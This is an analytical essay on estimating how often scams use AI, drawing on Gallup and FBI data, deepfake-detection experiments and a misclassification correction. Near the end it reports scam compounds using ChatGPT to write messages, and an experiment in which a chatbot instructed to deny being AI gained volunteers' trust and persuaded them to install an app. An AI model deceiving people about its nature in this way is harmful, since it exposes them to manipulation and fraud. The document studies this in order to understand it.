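A "yes" also does not mean that AI made the scam work. A victim may have noticed an artificial-looking photograph on a website but bought the goods because they were cheap. Researchers would have to compare similar attempts with and without AI to find out how many of these scams would have failed without it, which no survey of victims can do.

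One survey can't show whether AI is becoming more common in scams. If Gallup repeated it with the same number of respondents, the 12 percent figure would have to change by about five points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A real rise could mean either that more scammers were using AI or that more victims had learned to suspect it.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, began counting complaints related to AI in 2025. It counted 22,364 that year, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. It recorded no such figures for 2023 or 2024, so its data cannot yet show a trend.

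Gallup's share is more than five times as high, mainly because the two organisations counted different things. IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type, such as investment fraud, and can then add "descriptors". Under the FBI's definition, the AI descriptor applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply labels such as the crime type. The FBI doesn't say whether it finds the AI references by reading the complaints, searching them for keywords or both.

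A count of complaints that mention AI will miss many scams that used it. A woman who lost her savings to a fake trading site will probably tell the FBI who contacted her, where she sent the money and how much she lost. She may suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages but not think it worth mentioning. Gallup asked everyone who described a scam whether AI was involved, so she would have been prompted to think about it. A direct question can also produce a few careless or speculative "yes" answers that people wouldn't have volunteered in a complaint.

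The FBI's count has false positives too, because a complaint can refer to AI when no criminal used it. The count would include the victim of the imaginary trading robot, and might include somebody who wrote that a chatbot had advised them to complain. Only 63 complaints about copyright and counterfeiting referred to AI, but they accounted for $10.1 million of the $26.7 million lost in that category, or 38%. Some may have come from people who believed an AI company had copied their work, though this is a guess because the FBI doesn't describe the complaints. Such complaints would have nothing to do with scammers using AI.

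The 2.2% also includes complaints that aren't about fraud, such as harassment and data breaches, but removing these doesn't close the gap. IC3 received 452,868 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, and even if every complaint that referred to AI had been one of them, the share would be 4.9%, well below the 8.6% at the bottom of the range for Gallup's figure.

Differences in the mix of scams don't explain much either. Among the large categories, investment fraud complaints are the most likely to refer to AI, and investment fraud was more common in Gallup's survey (19% of scams) than in IC3's complaints (7%). But if it had also made up 19% of IC3's complaints, the share referring to AI would have risen only from 2.2% to about 2.7%.

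The shares for some of the larger categories of fraud, calculated from the FBI's tables, are:

| Crime type | Complaints referring to AI | Share of complaints of this type | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
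| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

(The FBI's full table by crime type accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. The FBI doesn't explain where the others went, which is strange because it also says that IC3 can add a descriptor only after selecting a crime type.)

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%. Complaints that refer to AI have about twice the average loss of other complaints, mostly because a larger share of them are about investments. The difference is only moderate among complaints of the same broad kind. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints that refer to AI and $117,000 for others. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,000.

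According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and to fake videos and voices of celebrities or company bosses to promote "investment clubs". A victim might later realise that a celebrity was fake, perhaps from a news story about the fraud, but would have much less evidence that AI had generated a conversation.

Fake calls from a relative in trouble, the best-known use of voice cloning, account for very little of the money lost. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to what the FBI calls distress scams, less than 1% of the AI total. The FBI doesn't make clear whether all of those calls involved a cloned voice. Many victims may not have reported their losses, and bail money for a grandchild is much less than a retirement fund.

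A few cases can greatly change the total losses from business email compromise. The 135 complaints that referred to AI had losses of $30.3 million, an average of about $224,000. Philippine Times' *AI and deepfakes driving $68 bn US scam epidemic*, a story from the Russian broadcaster RT, describes the 2024 case of the British engineering firm Arup. An employee sent fraudsters more than $25 million after a video call in which every other "colleague" was a deepfake. One more case of that size would have nearly doubled IC3's total for this category but left Gallup's figures unchanged, because Gallup asked about households, not companies.

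The AI descriptor applied to 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints, including those that gave no age. Yet older people's complaints accounted for 39% of the losses in the AI total. The FBI's data can't show whether scammers used AI on older people less often or whether older people were less likely to notice or mention it.

The FBI draws a stronger conclusion from its figures than they support. It notes that investment complaints with a reported AI connection came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap between the two totals isn't evidence for it, because the gap would be the same if none of the other investment scams had used AI.

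### Other surveys that asked about AI

Several companies have published much higher figures than Gallup's, mostly because they asked about contact with AI scams rather than losses. In *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), Truecaller, which makes a call-screening app, reports that 29.7% of the 1,614 US adults it surveyed said they had received a deepfake voice call impersonating a relative, a celebrity or a public figure. The same share of all US adults would be about 79 million people.

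Truecaller's figure is a share of all adults and includes people who hung up at once, while Gallup's 12% is a share of scams that succeeded, so the two don't conflict. A recorded call in a famous politician's voice might reach millions of people but cause very few of them to lose money.

Other results suggest caution about Truecaller's sample or questions, though. Truecaller found that 24.8% of adults had lost money, about four times the share who told Gallup they had been scammed in 2025. Differences in what counted as a scam could explain part of the gap. But if Truecaller's sample included too many people who had recently had trouble with scammers, its figure for deepfake calls would also be too high.

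A survey by Credit One Bank used an even broader measure. According to WMMO's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers*, more than 2 in 5 respondents had "encountered or been close to an AI scam". This could include people who lost thousands of dollars, deleted a suspicious message or heard about a relative's strange phone call. The result is a better measure of how familiar people are with the idea of AI scams than of how often scammers use AI. Nearly 84% had changed at least one financial habit out of worry about such scams, and over half had stopped answering calls from numbers they didn't recognise.

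An older survey by McAfee, which sells security software, did ask about losses. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* reports that McAfee surveyed 7,000 people in several countries. One in four had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. One in ten had personally received a message from a cloned voice, and 77% of them said they lost money as a result.

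Together, the last two figures imply that almost 8% of the people McAfee surveyed had lost money to a cloned voice, at a time when the tools were still new. In Gallup's survey, only 6% of US adults lost money to scams of any kind in 2025, and 24% had done so at some point in their adult lives. The countries and periods differ, but a success rate of 77% is hard to believe for any scam, since most attempts fail. People who lost money may have later found out, or decided, that the voice was a clone, while people who ignored the message never thought about it again. The survey would then have counted most of the successful scams and few of the failed ones.

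Among these surveys, Gallup's has the clearest base for its AI figure, because Gallup asked a random sample about one scam in which somebody lost money. AP-NORC's published summary gives no AI figure, but its poll asked about scammers who posed as friends or relatives. People can usually answer that question once they discover the deception, even if they never learn whether the scammer used a cloned voice, a hijacked account or a bad phone line.

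## Why victims may not know that AI was used

A victim can report that a scam included AI only if something revealed it during the scam or afterwards. How likely that is depends mainly on what the scammer used AI for. A victim can wonder whether a voice is cloned, but has no reason to suspect AI when reading a message that a chatbot has translated into good English.

### What scammers use AI for

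The FBI's 2025 report describes how criminals use AI in several kinds of fraud. Those who impersonate a company's boss use chatbots to write official-sounding emails, and may use a cloned voice to ask for a payment. Romance scammers create fake profiles and use chatbots to write their side of the conversation. The FBI has also warned about fake kidnappings in which criminals send the family doctored "proof of life".

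Some job applicants have disguised their voices in online interviews, possibly with deepfakes. The FBI thinks most of them want access to the employer's computer network. Interviewers sometimes noticed that the applicant's lips didn't match the words, or heard a cough but didn't see the applicant cough. Victims of ordinary consumer scams seldom get such a clear sign.

The table sorts the main uses by what a victim could notice:

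| Use of AI | What the victim encounters | What might reveal the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice or faking a video call | Someone familiar | Odd speech or lip movements |
| Faking a celebrity's endorsement | A famous face in an advert | A denial by the celebrity, or a news report |
| Making profile pictures | A stranger's face | A flaw in the picture |
| Writing messages, adverts and shop pages | Ordinary words and pictures | Very little |
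| Translating, drafting scripts and choosing targets | Nothing that points to AI | An investigation of the scammer |

The FBI's figures don't show how common each use of AI is. The FBI counts complaints that refer to AI by type of crime, not by what the AI did, so a romance scam in that count could involve a fake photograph, a cloned voice or a chatbot. The FBI describes the uses under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams", and some of the descriptions are closer to warnings than to findings.

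The FBI received about 73,000 complaints about investments in 2025, including about 1,600 about the investment clubs that it says use faked celebrities. Even if all of those clubs used deepfakes, they would account for only about 2% of investment complaints. But victims may not have recognised or reported every such club, and other investment scams can also use faked celebrities.

The uses of AI that victims never see are the hardest to count. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficked people to carry them out. Many of these workers presumably write to Americans in a second language, and a chatbot would make that much easier.

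AI can also conduct a whole phone call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments with ViKing, a system that combined a chatbot with an artificial voice and often persuaded people to give it sensitive information. Those experiments did not measure how many scammers make such calls.

### Recognising a cloned voice

People trying to spot a fake can mistake a fake for the real thing or the real thing for a fake. The overall share of correct answers can hide how often they make each mistake. If half the clips in a test are fake, a listener who calls every clip real will score 50% without detecting any fakes.

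For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States. They played short clips, half real and half cloned, to 300 listeners and asked which were which. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. They did better than guessing, but still mistook about 39% of the clones for real people.

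A separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener accepted a clone as the person it imitated 83% of the time, but confused two real people with similar voices only 11% of the time.

Three other teams have since tested clones made with various tools:

- Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each. One group of 50 people heard only the clones and real voices. Another 50 also heard generic AI voices, which don't imitate anyone in particular.
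- Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, cloned four well-known newsreaders and tested 30 people, who first heard a sample of each real voice.
- Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the recordings from Lavan's team to 172 people aged 18 to 30.

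| Experiment | Clones taken for real people | Real people taken for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 58% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices added | 70% | 28% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 37% | 30% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 49% | 44% |

In every test, listeners mistook more than a third of the cloned voices for real people. They also mistook more than a quarter of the real voices for AI. Scam victims can make that second mistake too, so some may report in a survey that AI was used when it wasn't.

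The exact percentages depend heavily on the recordings. Lavan's team removed background noise and breaths from both the real voices and the clones, so listeners had fewer clues than they might have on a real call. Because Ivory's team used the same recordings, the similar results are weaker evidence about clones in general than similar results from two separate experiments would be.

Knowing the speaker doesn't necessarily help people detect a cloned voice. In an earlier experiment that Gohsen and colleagues review, participants heard a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew and recognised it as fake only 37% of the time. Parents and grandparents know a relative's voice much better, but they may also be quicker to accept it as real.

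The experiment by Bhatti and colleagues came closest to an actual scam. They wrote four short scripts about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, had human speakers and generic AI voices read them, and played the 16 recordings to 22 Americans. The listeners' most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI recordings and "AI" for five of the eight human recordings.

In a small test by Bhatti and colleagues, with 22 people and 16 recordings, one analysis put the listeners' ability to tell the voices apart at about zero. The researchers also describe the listeners' 37.5% accuracy as worse than chance, which exaggerates how badly they did. Participants could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, and someone picking one of the three answers at random would be right only 33% of the time.

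The participants often relied on clues that no longer work. Many took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the humans and the AI. Participants who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 recordings, compared with 10 for the whole group.

Practice might help more than general advice, but brief practice hasn't done much to help people recognize artificial voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial voices after a short training session, but the listeners still couldn't tell the voices apart.

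A victim's confidence is also an uncertain guide to whether they are right. Gohsen and colleagues found that confident answers were more likely to be correct, but Ivory and colleagues found that confidence did not distinguish right answers about voices from wrong ones. Asking victims how sure they are that a voice was fake might therefore not help identify which of them are right.

### Recognising faked faces and video

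Scammers use still pictures for dating profiles, fake employees and supposed financial advisers. People are only slightly better than chance at telling artificial faces from real ones. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of face images with 13,197 participants. Their average accuracy was 56.1%, and they did better on real faces than on fake ones.

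Ivory's team also tested faces, showing each for under three seconds. Participants mistook 43% of the artificial faces for real ones and 26% of the real faces for artificial ones. They did better with faces than with voices, but those who were good at judging faces were not clearly better at judging voices.

Some fakes look more real than photographs. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, asked 147 younger and older adults to rate how real a set of faces looked. Both age groups rated the fakes as more real on average, and the difference was larger among people aged 60 and over. (The ratings were on a scale, so they don't translate directly into the two error rates.) Ivory and colleagues used pictures from a newer kind of image generator and found instead that participants called real faces real far more often than they did artificial ones.

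This fits the results of *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tested 524 people on faces from five image generators, including the one in ChatGPT. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, and faces from newer systems were not necessarily harder to recognise as AI-generated.

The flaws also differ from one generator to another. Guo's team found malformed teeth fairly often in pictures from two of the older systems but never in the ChatGPT pictures, so someone who has learned to check the teeth may wrongly conclude that a picture is real. More than half of the pictures from another system had unnaturally smooth skin. Some flaws were hard to see without enlarging the picture, which few people do with a profile photograph.

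Training that pointed out these flaws improved accuracy, and the 342 people tested again five months later showed no significant decline. But most scam victims have had no such training, and if they thought the picture was real at the time, they would need a reason to look at it again.

Video gives people more clues to judge by. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants mistook 108 of 390 deepfakes for real videos (28%) and 82 of 390 real videos for fakes (21%). They were just as confident about the deepfakes, despite making more mistakes on them.

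In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people were better than detection software at telling real five-second videos from fake ones. They missed about 29% of the fakes, but when they called a video fake, they were right 99% of the time. *Is this real?* also found that people did better than software on videos. With still images, people did no better than chance and tended to call the images real.

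In other experiments with sound and video, overall accuracy ranged from 63% to 88%. The 88% figure comes from hearing participants in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026). Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were less accurate, at 76%, mostly because they called more real material fake. This suggests that people use sound to confirm that a video is genuine, and that without it they more often mistake real videos for fakes.

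The lower figure comes from *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), which tested 110 people twice on the same collection of videos. The participants received feedback on their mistakes, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. They missed fewer fakes the second time but called real videos fake as often as before. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

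Researchers assembled that collection in 2021, so the results may overstate how well people recognise current deepfakes. On the other hand, a scammer on a live video call can't discard a bad take, as someone making an advert can. Neither kind of test shows how many victims recognise the faked videos that scammers use.

### Recognising AI in written messages

About half the scams in Gallup's survey were conducted mainly in writing, which gives people even fewer clues that AI was used than audio or video does. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers on all types of deepfakes, found that people's average accuracy in detecting them was 52% for text and 62% for audio. The 95% interval for text runs from 37% to 66%, so the average is indistinguishable from guessing.

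The text figure is an average across different kinds of writing, not a measurement for scam messages specifically. It also combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show whether readers more often take a chatbot for a person or a person for a chatbot. Still, there is little reason to expect victims to judge a short message about a missed delivery much more accurately than participants judged the texts in these experiments.

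Spelling mistakes and awkward phrases used to be a common warning sign in scam emails. Scammers can use a chatbot to remove them, which can make a scam harder to recognise. But correct English isn't evidence of AI, because banks, shops and competent human scammers write it too.

A long conversation might give the victim more evidence of whether AI was used, but that evidence is unreliable. Replies at all hours, or a supposed lover who forgets something important, could suggest a chatbot. But several workers may share one account, and a human scammer who talks to dozens of people will also forget things. Signs of a human are no more reliable, because a scammer can edit a chatbot's replies or take over when the victim asks a difficult question.

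The survey question is also harder to answer when a scam is partly the work of a person and partly the work of AI. Suppose a scammer wrote every message in another language and had a chatbot translate them. The scam used AI, but a person chose the lies, the plan and the timing. Even a victim who knew all this might reasonably answer no.

### How a victim's situation differs from an experiment

Participants in these experiments usually know that some of what they see or hear is fake. Ivory and colleagues point out that this should make people suspicious and improve their results. In everyday life, people generally assume that a voice or face is real unless they have a reason to doubt it. Even after being warned, participants in the experiment leaned towards answering "real".

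Participants can also give the task their full attention, while a victim may be frightened, in a hurry or listening on a bad phone line. Barrington and colleagues therefore expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory.

Gohsen and colleagues tested one part of this by distracting their listeners. While a recording played, participants watched changing digits on a screen and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They judged 66% of the recordings correctly, compared with 68% when they only listened, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most of them found the listening task just as easy or easier with the digits, and the digit task didn't reproduce the distress of hearing that a grandchild is in jail.

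A victim also has some advantages over a participant in these tests. Scam calls can last much longer than the test clips, and the victim can ask questions. In a small follow-up experiment by Barrington's team, 30 listeners were more accurate on longer clips, and their median accuracy was 77% on spontaneous speech, compared with 57% on scripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

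People who recognise a cloned voice during a call usually hang up and lose nothing, so they are mostly missing from Gallup's 472 cases. The survey contains mainly cases in which the victim didn't recognise the deception in time. The share of clones that listeners detect in an experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the share of AI scams that victims report.

Most victims who know that AI was used must have learned it afterwards, from information that study participants don't get. For example, a woman who has sent bail money can phone her grandson and find out that he was at home all day, which can reveal a fake she could not otherwise have detected.

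Victims are much less able to recognize other uses of AI afterward. When an order never arrives, the customer learns that the shop was fake, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote the product descriptions.

Victims may also not suspect AI because they have never heard of the technology. Washburn and colleagues cite a survey in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. Some of them might still recognise a description of a cloned voice, but they would be less likely to suspect one on their own. This may be one reason older people mention AI less often in their complaints to the FBI.

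### Why victims may blame AI for a human impostor

A grandmother who learns that her grandson never called knows that somebody else was on the phone, but not whether the voice was cloned. Scammers were making fake family-emergency calls long before they could clone voices. A caller who is crying and says very little may not need to sound much like the grandson, because the grandmother expects the voice to sound strange. A second person who claims to be a lawyer or police officer can then do most of the talking.

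A victim who mistook a stranger for her grandson has to explain the mistake afterwards. If she has seen a news report about voice cloning, she can explain it by saying that a computer copied his voice. That may be easier than admitting she believed a stranger, since many of the victims Gallup interviewed felt ashamed. No experiment described here has tested whether victims reason this way, but if they do, some will honestly but wrongly report that AI was used.

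An accurate imitation is some evidence of a clone, because Barrington's listeners accepted clones far more often than they accepted similar-sounding strangers. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people had more difficulty recognising the same faked speeches with an AI voice than with a voice actor.

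But this evidence can mislead victims if human impostors are much more common than voice clones. Suppose human impostors make 1,000 fake emergency calls for every 100 made with a cloned voice, and that they convince 11% of people while clones convince 83%, as in Barrington's experiment. Human impostors would then convince about 110 people and clones 83. If all of these people blamed AI, more than half would be wrong.

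The ten-to-one ratio is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real one. The 11% may also be a poor guide to actual calls. Barrington's team used software to find pairs of similar voices, which a scammer usually can't do. But their listeners were calm and heard the two voices one after the other, while a frightened relative has only a memory to compare with the voice on the phone.

The experiments show that people often mistake humans for machines. In Bhatti's study, 15 of the 22 participants said a man reading an urgent message about bank fraud was AI. Some participants chose AI for certain scripts, regardless of the voice, because they assumed that banks use automated callers. A victim of a human caller posing as the bank could make the same assumption.

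People can also think a voice is fake because they doubt what it says. One participant in Gohsen's experiment called recordings fake because the news in them seemed implausible, although the real and cloned voices said the same words. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that political content affected whether listeners thought a voice was real. Scam victims may be especially prone to this, because by the time they answer a survey they know the caller's story was false.

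Lavan and colleagues found that hearing convincing voice clones can make people doubt real voices. When they mixed recordings of 40 real speakers with generic AI voices, which were fairly easy to recognise, listeners called 19% of the real recordings AI. A different group heard the same real recordings mixed with convincing clones and called 38% of the real recordings AI. The researchers think this group may have started to second-guess themselves.

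News about voice cloning could have a similar effect, though reading about clones is different from listening to 40 of them. Ivory and colleagues mention earlier training on faces that made people more sceptical but no more accurate. The feedback in Hashmi's experiment didn't have this effect, perhaps because it corrected mistakes in both directions. Most public warnings give examples of AI scams but not of human impostors mistaken for AI.

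Some coverage makes it harder to tell which scams used AI. GovTech's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge* lists a call from a loved one in trouble, a realistic message and an investment offer, then says "These familiar scams are now powered by artificial intelligence". It adds that they cost Americans billions, although the FBI's total for complaints that referred to AI was below $1 billion. A reader who had fallen for one of these scams might reasonably conclude that it used AI.

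Researchers can pass on such conclusions too. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, includes one participant's account of older people she knew getting fake family-emergency calls that used AI voices. Her family agreed on code words to identify genuine calls, which is a sensible precaution against any impostor, whether or not the voices in those calls were cloned.

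The same study discusses an attack on another participant's boyfriend under the heading of AI-driven impersonation. The scammers used personal information, phone calls, text messages and emotional pressure to get money through Apple Pay. They may have used AI, but none of this requires it.

Independent evidence can sometimes show that a voice was AI-generated. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a political consultant was behind the call, and a magician had made the audio for $150. But most victims of a family-emergency scam never learn who called them, let alone how the caller produced the voice. Software can detect some clones from a recording, but few people record a call they believe is from their grandson.

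## How far the true AI share could be from 12 percent

Victims can miss AI that a scammer used, and they can blame AI when the scammer used none. The true number of AI scams is therefore:

true number = number reported + AI scams missed − scams wrongly blamed on AI

The 12% figure is an undercount only if the missed AI scams outnumber the scams that victims wrongly blamed on AI, so showing that AI is hard to notice doesn't prove an undercount. If most scams involve no AI, false "yes" answers can affect the 12% figure as much as they affect the count of victims.

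### The standard correction

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to scams, it needs two rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of AI scams that victims report as such. Specificity (Sp) is the share of scams without AI for which victims don't report any. If p is the share of all victims who say yes, then:

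true share = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose 1,000 people describe a scam and 120 say it included AI. Suppose also that victims recognise half of all AI scams (Se = 50%) and that 2% of victims of non-AI scams wrongly say AI was included (Sp = 98%).

If none of the 1,000 scams had used AI, 20 people would still have said yes. For each scam that used AI, the chance of a yes is 50% instead of 2%, which adds 0.48 to the expected number of yes answers. Getting from 20 to 120 takes another 100 yes answers, so about 208 of the 1,000 scams (100 ÷ 0.48), or 21%, used AI.

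| | Victim said yes | Victim did not say yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam used AI | 104 | 104 | 208 |
| Scam did not use AI | 16 | 776 | 792 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The formula follows the same steps. The numerator is the reported share minus the share of victims who would wrongly say yes if no scam had used AI. The denominator is how much more likely a victim is to say yes when the scam used AI.

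Other assumptions give very different results for the same 12%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True AI share | AI scams missed, per 1,000 | Scams wrongly blamed on AI, per 1,000 | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 21% | 104 | 16 | 14% to 28% |
| 30% | 98% | 36% | 250 | 13 | 24% to 48% |
| 80% | 95% | 9% | 19 | 45 | 5% to 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 25 | 95 | 0% to 13% |

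If victims recognise only half of all AI scams, the true share would depend on how many victims of other scams wrongly blame AI. It would be 21% if 2% of them do, and 5% if 10% do.

If half of AI scam victims recognise that AI was used, the 12% figure is correct when about 7% of victims of other scams wrongly say it was. The figure is too low if fewer of them make that mistake and too high if more do. If only 30% of AI scam victims recognise the AI, the 12% figure is correct when about 9.5% of the other victims wrongly report it.

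A survey figure like this can miss some cases and wrongly include others, but people who argue that it must be too low often consider only the missed cases. In *Fraud*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Jarvis (2026) gave a survey estimate that 48% of fraud in England and Wales was "cyber enabled" in the year to March 2024. He said this was probably an underestimate because many victims may not know how the criminal carried out the offence. But victims who don't know how a thief got their card number may also guess, wrongly, that it happened online. It is plausible that the estimate is too low, but anyone claiming so needs to argue that such wrong guesses are rarer than missed cases.

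The last column of the table adds the sampling error in the 12%, which is 3.4 points either way. The correction enlarges that error by dividing it by the formula's denominator, which is less than 1. With a specificity of 98%, the margin grows to about 7 points if the sensitivity is 50% and about 12 points if it is 30%. The calculated range for the 5% estimate starts below zero, so the table cuts it off at zero. All four ranges treat the two error rates as exactly known, although they are not.

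### Which inputs are known

Only the 12% comes from data. Nobody has measured sensitivity or specificity among scam victims, so the rates in the table are guesses.

If victims of AI scams are more likely to say yes than other victims are, the 12% result means that the rate of false "yes" answers can't be above 12% and the sensitivity can't be below 12% (leaving sampling error aside). The false "yes" rate would be 12% if no scam used AI and every "yes" was wrong, and the sensitivity would be 12% if every scam used AI and victims recognised 12% of them. The survey answers alone don't exclude either extreme, but the first isn't credible given the FBI's cases, and whether the second is credible depends on what counts as using AI.

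Laboratory accuracy rates can't be used to correct the survey's 12 percent figure. Using the rates from the experiment by Barrington and colleagues (60.8% for cloned voices and 67.4% for real ones) as the sensitivity and specificity gives an impossible true AI share of −73%, because listeners called about a third of the real voices AI. If scam victims made that mistake at the same rate, about 326 in 1,000 would say AI was used even if no scammer had used it, but only 120 in 1,000 did. Barrington's listeners had to choose between "real" and "AI" for every clip, while most people who describe a fake shop or a phishing text probably have no reason to think of AI.

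Edwards and colleagues advise discarding combinations that the observed share rules out, and trying a range of plausible values when no suitable measurements exist. The table above does only that. Its four cases are not equally likely, and they do not cover every possibility.

Even measured error rates may leave a lot of uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. After correction for the test's errors, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's specificity had included only 32 people without HIV. Correcting Gallup's figure would likewise require checking many scams that didn't involve AI, not just those in which victims reported AI.

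### What counts as using AI

"The scam included AI" could mean at least three things:

- The victim saw or heard a deepfake, including a cloned voice.
- Something the victim saw, heard or read was made with AI.
- The scammer used AI for any part of the work.

Each definition includes everything in the one before it. Messages that a chatbot only translated could fit the second definition or only the third, so a researcher would have to decide which.

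The same survey answers can be an overcount under one definition and an undercount under another. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 scams included a deepfake, and 36 of those victims said yes to AI. Another 240 included only other material made with AI, such as chatbot messages, and 48 of those victims said yes. In 200 more, the scammer used AI only out of sight, and 12 victims said yes. The remaining 500 involved no AI, but 24 victims said yes anyway. That makes 120 "yes" answers, or 12%. (All these numbers are invented.)

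| Definition | True share | Share of these scams that victims reported as AI | Missed, per 1,000 | Wrongly included, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake reached the victim | 6% | 60% | 24 | 84 |
| Any AI-made content reached the victim | 30% | 28% | 216 | 36 |
| The scammer used AI in any way | 50% | 19% | 404 | 24 |

In this example, the 12% is twice the true share of deepfake scams but less than a quarter of the share in which the scammer used AI at all. Some answers that would count as errors in an estimate of deepfakes are sensible. For example, a woman who correctly suspected that a chatbot was writing to her would say yes.

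A broader definition can only add to the true number of AI scams, while the number of "yes" answers stays at 120. Any undercount must therefore be largest under the broadest definition, unless the extra uses of AI never occur. The scams it adds are also the ones in which victims are least likely to notice AI. Even text that victims can read carefully is hard to recognize as AI-written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of AI, cites a study in which people mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time.

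Asking victims about AI use is useless when the AI leaves no trace they could notice. Suppose 5% of victims say yes whether or not the scammer used a chatbot to choose targets. Then 5% will say yes whether no scammers do this or all of them do. The bottom half of the formula is then zero, and as Edwards and colleagues explain, the answers contain no information about the true share.

The best evidence on hidden uses comes from people who have worked for scammers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from operations that lure victims into an online friendship or romance and then into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most had been low-level workers in compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked there. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT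 was part of their daily work.

Workers pasted rough drafts into a chatbot and asked it to rewrite them in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. They also used it to translate and to draft replies based on the victim's earlier messages. At least three quarters of the 34 workers described these uses. Fewer than 35% described trials in which one worker used a chatbot to talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a chatbot.

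For these compounds, the share of scams that used AI in some way could be close to 100%, but the share with a deepfake could be much smaller. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine, but the researchers describe video calls as rare, and some operators used a human stand-in instead. A victim who had exchanged messages for two months and never made a video call might tell Gallup that the scam didn't include AI, which would be correct under the narrow definition but not the other two.

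The 100% can't be extended to scams in general. Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts rather than at random, and several may have worked for the same operation. They also studied only one type of scam, in which a chatbot is especially useful because the scammer has to write in a foreign language for weeks. A scammer running a fake shoe shop needs only one web page, and may have copied it from a real shop.

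Victims may come to trust a chatbot without noticing that it is one, even over a long conversation. In an experiment by the same team, 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a chatbot instructed to deny being AI, and the researchers added typing errors and delays to its messages. The volunteers trusted it more than the human partner, and 46% installed an app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human. The human partners had only six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better. The experiment is still a reason to think that sensitivity is low for this kind of AI use, even when victims have weeks to form an impression.

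### Testing the FBI's inference

The FBI compares $632 million in AI-linked investment losses with the total of more than $8 billion. This comparison doesn't show that many victims were unaware AI was involved unless AI is known to be common in the remaining cases.

Any number of the 68,628 investment complaints that didn't mention AI could still have involved it. If scammers used AI in 10% of these cases, that would be about 6,900 complaints, and if they used it in half, about 34,000.

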